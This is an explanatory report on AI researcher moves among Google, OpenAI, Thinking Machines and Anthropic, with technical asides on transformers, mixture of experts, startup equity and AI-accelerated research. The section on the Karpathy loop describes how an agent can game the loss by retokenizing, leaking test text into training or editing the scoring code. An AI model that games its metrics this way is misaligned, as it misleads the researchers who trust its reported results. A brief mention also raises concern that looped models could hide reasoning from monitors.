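Nobody outside the companies knows whether Google held money back, because Shazeer's salary, his share grants, any promise to stay for a set time and any sum he gave up by leaving are private. Kahn guesses, reasonably, that by June 2026 Shazeer had stayed long enough to collect his full payment. If Shazeer did give up a large amount, OpenAI probably had to replace it, but his terms there are private too.

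The $2.7 billion Google paid comes to about $120 million for each of the roughly 22 months Shazeer stayed. That figure overstates his price, because Google also got a licence and about 30 other researchers, some of whom may still work there. When he left, Google kept the Gemini models he had helped build, and 龙 reports that he had led pretraining for the newest generation. Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) credits Google with closing the gap to OpenAI in several areas in the year before he left. Google had many other researchers and vast computing power, so no one can tell how much of that progress it owed to him.

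### Three papers and what they changed

Shazeer's papers give a better idea of what such a researcher can contribute. Three of them deal with the practical problem of getting more out of a given amount of computing hardware.

The best known of the papers Shazeer co-wrote is *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer in 2017. Most earlier language systems read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary, so a computer had to finish the earlier words before it could process the later ones. A transformer compares all the words in a training text at once, a job that graphics chips can divide among thousands of small processors.

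For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model computes three lists of numbers. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key represents what it offers to others, and the value is the information it passes on. In the sentence "The pilot thanked the engineer because she had found the fault", the query for "she" might match the key for "engineer" closely, so that the model adds much of the value for "engineer" to its representation of "she". The formula for all tokens together is:

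attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query and key. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the model uses these weights to average the values.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a useful range. If d is 128 and the numbers in the queries and keys vary independently with a typical size of 1, the scores have a typical size of about 11. With scores that large, softmax would give nearly all the weight to one token and the model would learn very slowly. The division reduces their typical size to 1.

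A transformer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, side by side, so that each can pick up a different kind of relationship. A note in the paper credits Shazeer with proposing both scaled attention and the use of multiple heads. The paper reports that the transformer beat the best earlier results on a standard English-to-German translation test by more than two points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The best English-to-French model trained for only three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

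Earlier in 2017, Shazeer and six co-authors had published *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, on the sparsely gated mixture of experts. Their design replaces one large block with many smaller networks, the experts, and adds a gate that picks a few of them for each token. If x is the input and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer's output is:

y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

The gate computes the weights in two steps:

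H(x)ᵢ = (xW)ᵢ + ε · softplus((xU)ᵢ)

G(x) = softmax(KeepTopK(H(x), k))

W and U are tables of learned numbers, ε is random noise drawn separately for each expert, and the softplus function keeps the amount of noise positive. KeepTopK leaves the k highest scores unchanged and sets the others to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of exactly zero, so the computer can skip those experts.

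Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The gate keeps the two highest scores, and softmax turns them into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's. The other two experts don't run, so the layer has the parameters of four experts but does only about as much computation as two.

The hard part is getting the gate to use all the experts. An expert that does slightly better at the start gets more tokens, learns more from them and then attracts even more, until most of the others sit idle. The random noise gives other experts a chance, and a penalty during training grows when the gate spreads its weights unevenly. These methods made it possible to build layers with up to 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which was enormous for 2017. The approach took years to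 become standard, but according to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, more than 60% of frontier models released in 2025 use it.

Shazeer wrote the last of the three, *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), alone. It deals with running a trained model efficiently. A transformer produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones. The computer stores the earlier tokens' keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. In a long conversation this store becomes very large, and the chip spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory instead of calculating.

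In multi-query attention, Shazeer's solution, each head keeps its own queries, but all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. If each head had its own keys and values, a hypothetical model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, each of dimension 128, would store 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 = 262,144 numbers per token, where the 2 stands for keys and values. At 2 bytes per number, that is 512 KiB per token, or 4 GiB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. Sharing one set of keys and values in each layer would reduce the 4 GiB to 128 MiB.

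| Sets of keys and values per layer | Memory per token | Memory for 8,192 tokens | Conversations that fit in 40 GiB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (one per head) | 512 KiB | 4 GiB | 10 |
| 8 (groups of four heads) | 128 KiB | 1 GiB | 40 |
| 1 (all heads share) | 16 KiB | 128 MiB | 320 |

A chip with 40 GiB free could therefore hold 320 such conversations in memory at once instead of 10. In Shazeer's translation tests, the time to generate each token fell from about 46 microseconds to about 4, while quality dropped slightly. Google researchers later developed the grouped version in the middle row of the table, a compromise that recovers most of the lost quality. Meta used this version in its largest Llama 2 model in 2023.

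### What a rival gains when the ideas are public

Meta used that idea without hiring Shazeer, and OpenAI built every GPT model on the transformer without him. Anyone can read the three papers for free, so OpenAI probably recruited him for more than the ideas in them.

Meta's experience suggests that reading a paper is not enough to put its method into practice. The company was behind on mixture of experts when it built Llama 4, although the paper had been public for years. Its researchers knew the formula, but they also had to judge how many experts to use, how to spread them over thousands of chips and how strongly to push the gate towards using them evenly.

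Shazeer also knows about unpublished work. Papers mostly describe what succeeded, and frontier labs now keep many of their best methods secret. As a co-lead of Gemini, he would have seen which promising designs failed, and at what size. If a lab has ten candidate designs that each cost $20 million to test, a new colleague who can tell from experience that five are hopeless saves it $100 million.

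This is also where what he can offer OpenAI comes closest to infringing Google's legal rights. Trade-secret law generally lets people use their skill and general experience in a new job, but forbids them to pass on confidential details. The line is hard to draw for failed experiments, because someone who knows that a design does not work may simply never propose it. Google gave no public hint of a dispute when he left. The company thanked him for his contributions and wished him well, 龙 reports. His good judgement should stay useful for longer than his inside knowledge of Gemini, which loses value quickly as Google changes its models.

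Shazeer may attract other researchers to OpenAI too. About 30 people moved with him from Character.AI to Google in 2024, but this is weak evidence that they moved because of him. Google, a much richer company, was offering them jobs, and Character.AI was about to give up the work they had been doing.

Shazeer's own career is the best argument against paying billions for judgement. He had a free hand and millions of users at Character.AI, but the company still could not afford to keep competing. At Google he had some of the largest computing systems in the world, yet Gemini had fallen behind Claude and GPT by June 2026. Christopher Manning, who directs Stanford's AI laboratory, called Shazeer "clearly a great person in that space" when he discussed the 2024 deal with the Wall Street Journal, but asked whether he was 20 times as good as other people.

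A design that cuts the cost of training by 10% saves $2 million for a startup that spends $20 million, and $100 million for a lab that spends $1 billion. The same decision is worth 50 times as much at the larger lab, even though the person making it is no cleverer. This helps explain why Shazeer was worth more to Google than to his own startup, and why the few companies with the most computing power bid the most for people like him. Mistakes also cost more at a larger lab, so a wrong choice of architecture at OpenAI could waste a great deal of money.

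AI systems may also come to do part of this work. Dubach says that AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, found a way to speed up one part of Gemini's computations by 23%, which cut the model's total training time by 1%. This is a smaller improvement than inventing the transformer, but labs value researchers such as Shazeer for efficiency gains like this. Axios points out that, for now, companies are trying to automate AI research while paying extraordinary sums to the few people who know how to direct it. The premium for those people should shrink if AI systems become good at choosing which architectures to try.

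### His work at OpenAI

OpenAI told its staff on Wednesday, June 17, 2026, that Shazeer was joining. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, announced that Shazeer would lead architecture research. 龙, relaying a report by The Information, says Shazeer will look for new architectures and continue to develop the transformer. The transformer work could produce results sooner, since OpenAI can add an improved form of attention to its existing systems without rebuilding them around a new design.

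In a short announcement, Shazeer said he looked forward to working with "the exceptional team there". He called leaving Google a difficult decision and praised his old colleagues, but did not describe a research plan. Sam Altman's reply didn't describe one either. Altman said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI's earliest days. "only took 10 years," he wrote. "i think it will be worth the wait!"

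OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra about 11 weeks later. In September Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that part of the model uses a design known as a looped transformer, or recurrent depth. A looped transformer sends its input through the same layers several times, instead of through a long stack of different layers. A block of 10 layers that runs four times therefore does as much processing as 40 layers but stores the numbers for only 10. Kahn wrote that the method can make models considerably more efficient, but that safety experts fear it will make an AI agent's reasoning harder for people to monitor. A model that does more of its thinking inside the loop may write less of it down. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calls the accounts of Astra's architecture rumours and asks whether looping hides a model's reasoning at all.

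Shazeer is unlikely to have shaped Astra's design, although its reuse of layers to save memory resembles his earlier work. OpenAI had probably settled the main design before he arrived, since it then had to train the model on more than 100,000 graphics chips and test it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not mention him in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and said that the company was not discussing the model's architecture. When discussing what would count as human-level AI, Brockman called whether a system is a transformer "or something else" a detail. That may be true for users, but the architecture has a large effect on what OpenAI pays to train and run its models.

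OpenAI keeps its designs secret, so outsiders may never learn which of them came from Shazeer. At Google he published papers that competitors could read and copy, but the public record of his first months at OpenAI is little more than the announcement of his job. Meta took 8 to 13 months to produce its first models after it started again in 2025. On a similar schedule, a model Shazeer shaped from the start would appear between February and July 2027, or somewhat earlier if OpenAI could build on work already under way.

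## Barret Zoph and the break-up of Thinking Machines' founding team

Barret Zoph joined Google Brain in 2016, and in 2021 he, Shazeer and William Fedus published *Switch Transformers*, which simplified the mixture of experts by sending each token to a single expert. Between September 2024 and August 2026 he went from OpenAI to the startup Thinking Machines Lab, back to OpenAI, and then back to Google. Thinking Machines lost four of its six founders in less than a year, which added to doubts about whether startup labs can keep their founders.

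### How the team came together

Zoph joined OpenAI in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, and ran its post-training team day to day, according to IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026). To post-train ChatGPT, OpenAI first had people write good answers for the model to imitate. People then compared several of the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict which ones people prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the second scored highly.

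Zoph and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, both announced in late September 2024 that they were leaving the company. Thinking Machines launched publicly the following February, with Murati as chief executive, Zoph as chief technology officer, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as chief scientist. The other founders were Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. All six had worked at OpenAI.

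Investors put about $2 billion into the startup before it had released a product. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) named Andreessen Horowitz as the lead investor, with Accel and Conviction Partners among the others. The $10 billion in the headline excludes the new investment, while the $12 billion that most reports have used since July 2025 includes it.

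In summer 2025, Meta offered several Thinking Machines researchers large packages, and all of them declined, according to Palazzolo in *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati*. Murati sent her staff a flattering news report about Meta's failed recruiting effort. But Tulloch, who had turned down Meta's largest reported offer, joined Meta late that year.

### The dismissal in January 2026

Murati dismissed Zoph on January 14, 2026. She announced on X that the company had parted ways with him and that Soumith Chintala, who had helped create the widely used AI software PyTorch, would become chief technology officer. The same day, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph, Metz and a third researcher, Sam Schoenholz, were joining OpenAI. Simo wrote that this had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s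 AI Startup* (2026).

A person familiar with the matter told The Information that Metz and Schoenholz resigned in separate Slack messages during the meeting where Murati told staff about Zoph. Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reported on Thursday to be leaving, with Guy going to OpenAI.

The two sides disagree about why Murati dismissed Zoph. The Information's source said she told staff it was for poor performance and speaking with competitors. According to the publication Core Memory, she told them it was for "unethical conduct". The Wall Street Journal's sources, as summarised in The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, said she was concerned about his productivity and had learned the previous summer that he was in a relationship with a junior colleague who did not report to him. A source in WIRED's *Inside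 OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* said Thinking Machines' leaders believed he had committed serious misconduct, and that the company had raised concerns internally about whether he had shared confidential information with competitors. Zoph told the Journal that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving". He said it had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him, and called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory". He also said that managers commonly return to individual technical work, as he had, and that he had contributed to several projects before taking time off for illness and a death in his family. Simo told OpenAI's staff in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct.

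WIRED's source said Murati fired Zoph before she knew he was going to OpenAI, while Simo wrote that Murati knew he might leave. Both statements can be true, but no public account establishes why she fired him.

### From enterprise sales back to research

Simo initially announced that Zoph would report to her and that Metz and Schoenholz would report to him. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, noted that none of the three would work under OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, and thought this might mean they wanted to build products. OpenAI soon put Zoph in charge of selling its AI to businesses. The job was important because the company had promised to drop its "side quests" and concentrate on enterprise customers and coding before its IPO.

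Zoph held the position for five months. The Verge's *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* (2026) reported on June 19 that OpenAI had confirmed his exit to the press. He posted a goodbye message on the company's Slack. Neither he nor OpenAI gave a public reason.

Zoph was running enterprise sales, so his departure fits more with a series of exits from OpenAI's product and business side than with a loss of researchers. Three executives announced in April that they were leaving, according to Fortune (2026): Srinivas Narayanan, the technology chief for business applications; Bill Peebles, who led the Sora video app; and Kevin Weil, who led the science division. Zoph's exit could still matter to investors in the IPO, since sales to businesses were a large part of what OpenAI was promising them.

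On August 26 Zoph announced that he was joining Google DeepMind as a vice president of research. A Google spokesman, Thomas Schoenfelder, said Zoph would bring his experience of reinforcement learning and post-training to the Gemini team. Zoph had most recently been running a sales organisation, so the hire strengthened Google without weakening OpenAI's research. The short Reuters report by Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat (2026), *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, mentions his title of vice president of research at OpenAI without explaining that he held it during his first period there. A reader could easily conclude that Google had taken a research leader from OpenAI two months after losing Shazeer to it.

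Zoph joined DeepMind after Demis Hassabis stepped aside as its chief executive earlier that month. Reuters' sources said that some teams were also moving out of DeepMind into the rest of Google.

Weng left Thinking Machines during the summer for a narrower job, reportedly working at OpenAI on AI that improves AI. After her exit, only Murati and Schulman remained of the six founders.

| Founder | Left Thinking Machines | Went to | Later move |
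|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Late 2025 | Meta | Announced his exit in September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | January 14, 2026 | OpenAI | Left in June, announced move to Google DeepMind in August |
| Luke Metz | January 14, 2026 | OpenAI | Meta, August 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | Summer 2026 | OpenAI, reportedly | None reported by early August |

Two of OpenAI's three January recruits stayed only five to seven months. The established labs also had trouble keeping these people, which weakens the argument that problems at Thinking Machines caused them to leave the startup.

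### Why a startup lab is exposed

Thinking Machines had no product and almost no revenue when investors valued it at $12 billion. They were paying for what they thought its people would build, so each founder who left took away part of what they had paid for. The loss also comes at a bad time if the company needs more money. In January 2026 it was trying to raise $4 billion to $5 billion at a valuation of up to $50 billion, and new investors would want to know why its technology chief had left.

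An anonymous former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines employees speculated to Kahn and Goldman that Simo had seen a chance to damage that fundraising. The same researcher thought money was the main reason for the departures, and said OpenAI was offering people "insane packages" to return.

A startup lab can offer its founders shares that may one day be worth billions, but it can't match the cash that Google, Meta or OpenAI pays large numbers of researchers. The shares are also hard to sell and riskier than the company's valuation suggests. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which let them recover their money before founders and employees receive anything. If the sale price is high enough, investors do better by converting to ordinary shares and taking their percentage.

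The table uses the example of a founder who owns 2% of a company after investors have put in $2 billion at a total valuation of $12 billion. It assumes the usual form of preferred shares, no debt and no later funding rounds. Thinking Machines' own terms are private.

| The company sells for | Investors receive | The founder receives |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |
| $6 billion | $2 billion | $96 million |
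| $12 billion | $2 billion | $240 million |
| $40 billion | $6.7 billion | $800 million |

At half the valuation, the founder's stake is worth well under half as much. Suppose Meta offers this founder $100 million in shares, and the founder expects the startup to sell for either $12 billion or no more than $2 billion. On money alone, staying is better only if the chance of the higher price is above 42%, because the stake would be worth $240 million at that price and 42% of that is about $100 million. The founder may also have to wait years for a sale or an IPO, whereas some researchers at Google and Meta can sell their shares within months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares fall in between, since both companies were private in January 2026 but already discussing going public.

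Access to more computing power is another reason to leave a startup. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes a bigger system than most startups can get. The established labs spend billions on data centres and buy so many chips that Nvidia treats them as priority customers. Google also designs its own. However, a startup with few customers can use nearly all its chips for research, while researchers at the large labs compete for capacity with products that hundreds of millions of people use.

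People may also become impatient when a lab is slow to decide what to make. The former OpenAI researcher described frustration inside Thinking Machines about its product plans, but said the company had recently resolved the problem. Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's startup, raised its first $1 billion in 2024 and had not released a model when its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025.

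A startup can't count on its investors to protect it when a rival hires away its staff, because they may also own part of the rival. Andreessen Horowitz led the $2 billion round in Thinking Machines and is also a major backer of OpenAI. When a researcher moves from one to the other, a gain in the firm's OpenAI shares may offset some of the loss in its Thinking Machines shares. The founders who stay usually have nearly all their wealth in the weakened company. There is no evidence that Andreessen Horowitz encouraged the January hires, but it had less to lose from them than an investor with shares only in the startup.

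### Newcomer's argument

Two days after Zoph's dismissal, Renbarger and Weber connected this conflict to a broader problem in Newcomer. They wrote that firms such as Andreessen Horowitz are in effect funding competing companies to bid against each other for the same people. Until recently, venture investors had worried little about a founder quitting for a $100 million job, but now they had to plan for it. Even the richest startups had to find money to keep their researchers as well as to buy computing power, while competing with companies that make huge profits.

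The bidding had also spread beyond the labs that train foundation models. Newcomer's sources said that Cursor, which makes a coding application, was making offers of $10 million or more and had won over one intern with a $20 million package. Renbarger and Weber expected more raids and more deals in which a company hires a startup's team. They also expected lawsuits, because much of a lab's intellectual property is in its researchers' heads. They said startups would need "a hell of a work environment".

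Renbarger and Weber supported the idea that the January exits might point to a bubble by comparing Zoph and Metz with Gross and Nat Friedman, who had joined Meta for large sums. The comparison fits Gross better than it fits Zoph, who by Thinking Machines' account did not choose when to leave. The article also calls Friedman a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, but its founders were Sutskever, Gross and Daniel Levy.

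The article's other explanation for high pay was that a few people account for much of a company's worth. If that is right, Thinking Machines' valuation should have collapsed as its founders left, so what happened next helps to test the explanation.

### What Thinking Machines did without them

In January the startup's only product was Tinker, a service that lets developers fine-tune open models, or train them further for particular tasks. On July 15 it released its first foundation model, Inkling, a mixture of experts with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion run for any given token. Willison (2026) reports in *Inkling* that the company trained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video and let anyone download and modify it. He also remarks that the documentation was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs and disclosed almost nothing of interest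 about the training data.

Inkling scored 41 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to the news site NeuronFeed. That was the highest score for an American model with downloadable weights, three points above Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Inkling trailed Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 on some tests. In the final phase of Inkling's training, Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

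Thinking Machines wanted businesses to adapt its Inkling model to their own needs and pay for the tools to do it, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Axios reported that Inkling is not one of the strongest models and that the company was not trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks. This strategy suits a lab that has lost senior researchers, since customers who want a model they can modify may accept one less capable than Claude or GPT. But Axios added that the company was already training more powerful successors.

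After further testing, Thinking Machines also published Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters. A machine-written brief from the Chinese site DoNews, *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, reports that the company announced Inkling 2 Small on November 5. According to the brief, the new model has 594 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Inkling-Small, but uses only 17 billion of them for each token.

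The founders who left may well deserve some of the credit for Inkling. Weng stayed until about the time of its release, and Zoph and Metz were there while the company chose its early research direction. Still, the remaining team finished a very large model six months after losing its technology chief, so the lab did not depend entirely on a few founders.

Thinking Machines' business also grew, reaching annualised revenue of at least a few hundred million dollars by September, according to PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*, which relayed a report by The Information. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* first put the new investment at $1 billion or more. The Information later raised the figure to between $5 billion and $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia would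 fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. Nvidia's share would therefore be $2.5 billion to $3 billion, which would give it a good reason to keep the startup supplied with chips and so help with the shortage of computing power. The startup would presumably spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips.

Thinking Machines' $40 billion valuation is four times its 2025 valuation of $10 billion, both before new investment. It is also about a fifth below the $50 billion the company sought before Zoph and Metz left. Losing founders may explain some of that gap. But by September the company had a model and much more revenue, which should have raised its valuation, so the departures may have lowered it by more than $10 billion.

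Investors may not have paid that price. On November 6, two months after the first reports, Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* still described the company as preparing to raise the money. It also reported that a third of the team had left, some for Meta.

The fundraising counts against the idea that a few founders made up most of the company's worth, but it could also reflect a bubble, in which a startup could lose most of its founders and still quadruple its valuation. If annual revenue is $300 million, a $40 billion valuation is more than 130 times revenue. Investors who pay that much are still betting mostly on what the company might become, as they were in 2025.

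The founders of Mistral, a French startup lab, stayed together longer. Arthur Mensch, who came from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta, founded it in April 2023. All three were still running it 29 months later, in September 2025, when the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-making machines, led an investment that valued it at €11.7 billion. Thinking Machines had lost four founders within about 18 months of its public launch.

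Mistral's founders had some advantages. The founders' stake was split only three ways, and they were building a national champion in Paris, away from the Californian labs that were hiring each other's staff. They also released their first model much sooner, five months after founding the company, though at 7 billion parameters it was far smaller than Inkling. Thinking Machines took 17 months, and by then half of its founders had left.

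## What Anthropic hired Karpathy and Jumper to do

Anthropic hired Andrej Karpathy in May 2026 to use Claude to speed up the research that produces new Claude models. It has said far less about John Jumper's job. Journalists linked his hiring to biology because of his Nobel-winning work on proteins, but Google had largely finished with that project before he left.

### Karpathy's task

Karpathy explained his move in a post on X, which Quartz (2026) quotes. He thought the next few years "at the frontier of LLMs will be especially formative" and wanted to "get back to R&D". He planned to return eventually to his work in education. His pay is private.

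Karpathy joined the pretraining team and reports to its head, Nick Joseph, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*. Joseph had also worked at OpenAI and was one of Anthropic's early hires. The position is fairly modest for someone who once directed AI at Tesla. It fits a pattern described in The Sequence, a newsletter about AI research, which wrote that Anthropic had been recruiting chief technology officers of billion-dollar companies as ordinary researchers. But Karpathy does get to build a team, whose purpose, according to Axios, is to use Claude to accelerate pretraining research.

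The Sequence described the job as building a loop in which the current Claude improves the next one. That fairly describes the aim, but people still design the loop, decide what it should measure and choose which results they trust enough to use in an expensive training run.

### How the loop works

Karpathy had built a small loop of this kind before he joined Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that he let an AI agent improve training code on its own, which he called autoresearch and others came to call "the Karpathy Loop". Fortune thinks his new job is more or less to teach that method. In outline, it works like this:

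1. The agent proposes a change to the training program, such as a different learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the numbers inside the model.
2. It trains a small model with the change, using a fixed amount of time or computing power.
3. It measures how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training.
4. If the result beats the previous best, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the earlier program and tries something else.
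5. After many rounds, researchers apply the surviving changes to a larger model, and then to a larger one again, before they risk a full-size run.

The usual measure in step 3 is the loss:

loss = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1 in 8 every time, its loss is 3 bits. A lower loss is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the loss as a measure of how well a model can compress text, because a computer needs fewer bits to store a token that the model gave a high probability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the loss an excellent research tool and says that it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

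Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. He said that applying them to a larger model cut its training time by 11%. Fewer than 3% of the experiments produced an improvement, but that matters little when the agent can run them all without supervision. A human researcher might try a few changes a day and would soon tire of so many failures.

### Where the loop goes wrong

Some apparent improvements are only luck. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same program end with slightly different losses. If Karpathy's 20 changes contributed equally, each saved about 0.6%, a difference small enough to come from a lucky start. If luck made one in 40 useless changes look good enough to keep, an agent that tried 700 useless changes would report about 17 improvements. The number of surviving changes is therefore weak evidence that the method works. The 11% saving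 on a larger model is much better evidence, because lucky results mostly disappear in a new test.

A real improvement can also vanish at a larger scale. In pretraining, the part of the loss that a lab can still remove tends to fall as a power of C, the computing power used. Suppose this part is 2 / C^0.05 for the current design and 1.9 / C^0.045 for a new one, where C is 1 in the small test.

| Computing power, compared with the small test | Removable loss, current design | Removable loss, new design |
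|---|---|---|
| Same | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 times | 1.42 | 1.39 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The new design is 5% better in the small test and still slightly better at 1,000 times the size, but it falls behind at about 28,500 times. An agent with only small-test results would keep the design, and the lab would discover the mistake in its most expensive run.

Labs guard against this by testing at several sizes, but larger tests take more computing power. If a larger test uses 100 times as much as a small one, retesting the 20 survivors one by one takes nearly three times as much as all 700 small tests. Claude can propose ideas with few resources, but testing them takes chips, which Anthropic was short of when it hired Karpathy. Two weeks earlier, as The Sequence noted, it had announced a lease on a data centre with roughly 220,000 chips to relieve a shortage that had forced it to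 limit how much paying customers could use Claude.

The agent may also lower the loss without improving the model. Suppose a model gives a certain word a probability of 1 in 4,096, for a loss of 12 bits. If the agent changes the program so that the word becomes two tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 64, the loss per token halves to 6 bits, but the model predicts the word no better than before. Measuring bits per letter instead of per token would prevent this. An agent could also let some of the test text into the training data, or edit the code that computes the score. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the loop keeps any change that lowers the loss. Researchers can keep the test text and the scoring code out of the agent's reach, but only if they anticipate these loopholes.

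Even an honestly reported loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs set themselves common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining the drawbacks of such a limit. The loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan's view is that reinforcement learning now drives the gains in capability.

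If that is right, Karpathy is speeding up a stage that contributes a shrinking share of progress. Still, later training starts from the pretrained model, and Meta attributes some of Muse Wonder's improvement to a larger one.

Anthropic does not appear to have credited any published result to Karpathy's team. Kaplan's curve shows the loss falling from one generation of models to the next, but not how much of the drop came from the team's work, better data or more chips.

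### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Some of its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about 15 people and studying internal data. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains METR's main estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

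The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. By that guess, if the pace had risen from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI.

*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's finding, which covers benchmark scores on well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how those scores relate to wider usefulness.

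This acceleration began about seven months before Karpathy arrived, so he can't have started it. METR published no separate figures for pretraining, where he works, so readers can't tell whether that part of the company sped up more or less than the rest. His team still needs people as well as Claude. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

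METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold details that could help other developers. That is a plausible commercial reason, but the redactions leave the public to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment for the assessment. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

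METR found a smaller speedup, of 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their real ability, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace, though he says the public models alone could support that view. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's figure surprised at least some well-informed people.

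Anthropic was more cautious in public than in its internal estimates. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private estimate was just below two and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a twofold speedup plausibly caused by AI as a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

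### Researchers, chips and bottlenecks

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra attributes progress to more training compute and to better methods, which get more out of each unit of compute. Suppose each source used to add one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four while compute still adds one, better methods must add three, so researchers have to find them three times as fast.

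Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula that gives the two equal weight:

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments stays on its past trend, making discoveries two to three times as fast, the range Cotra uses, takes four to nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas are found first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

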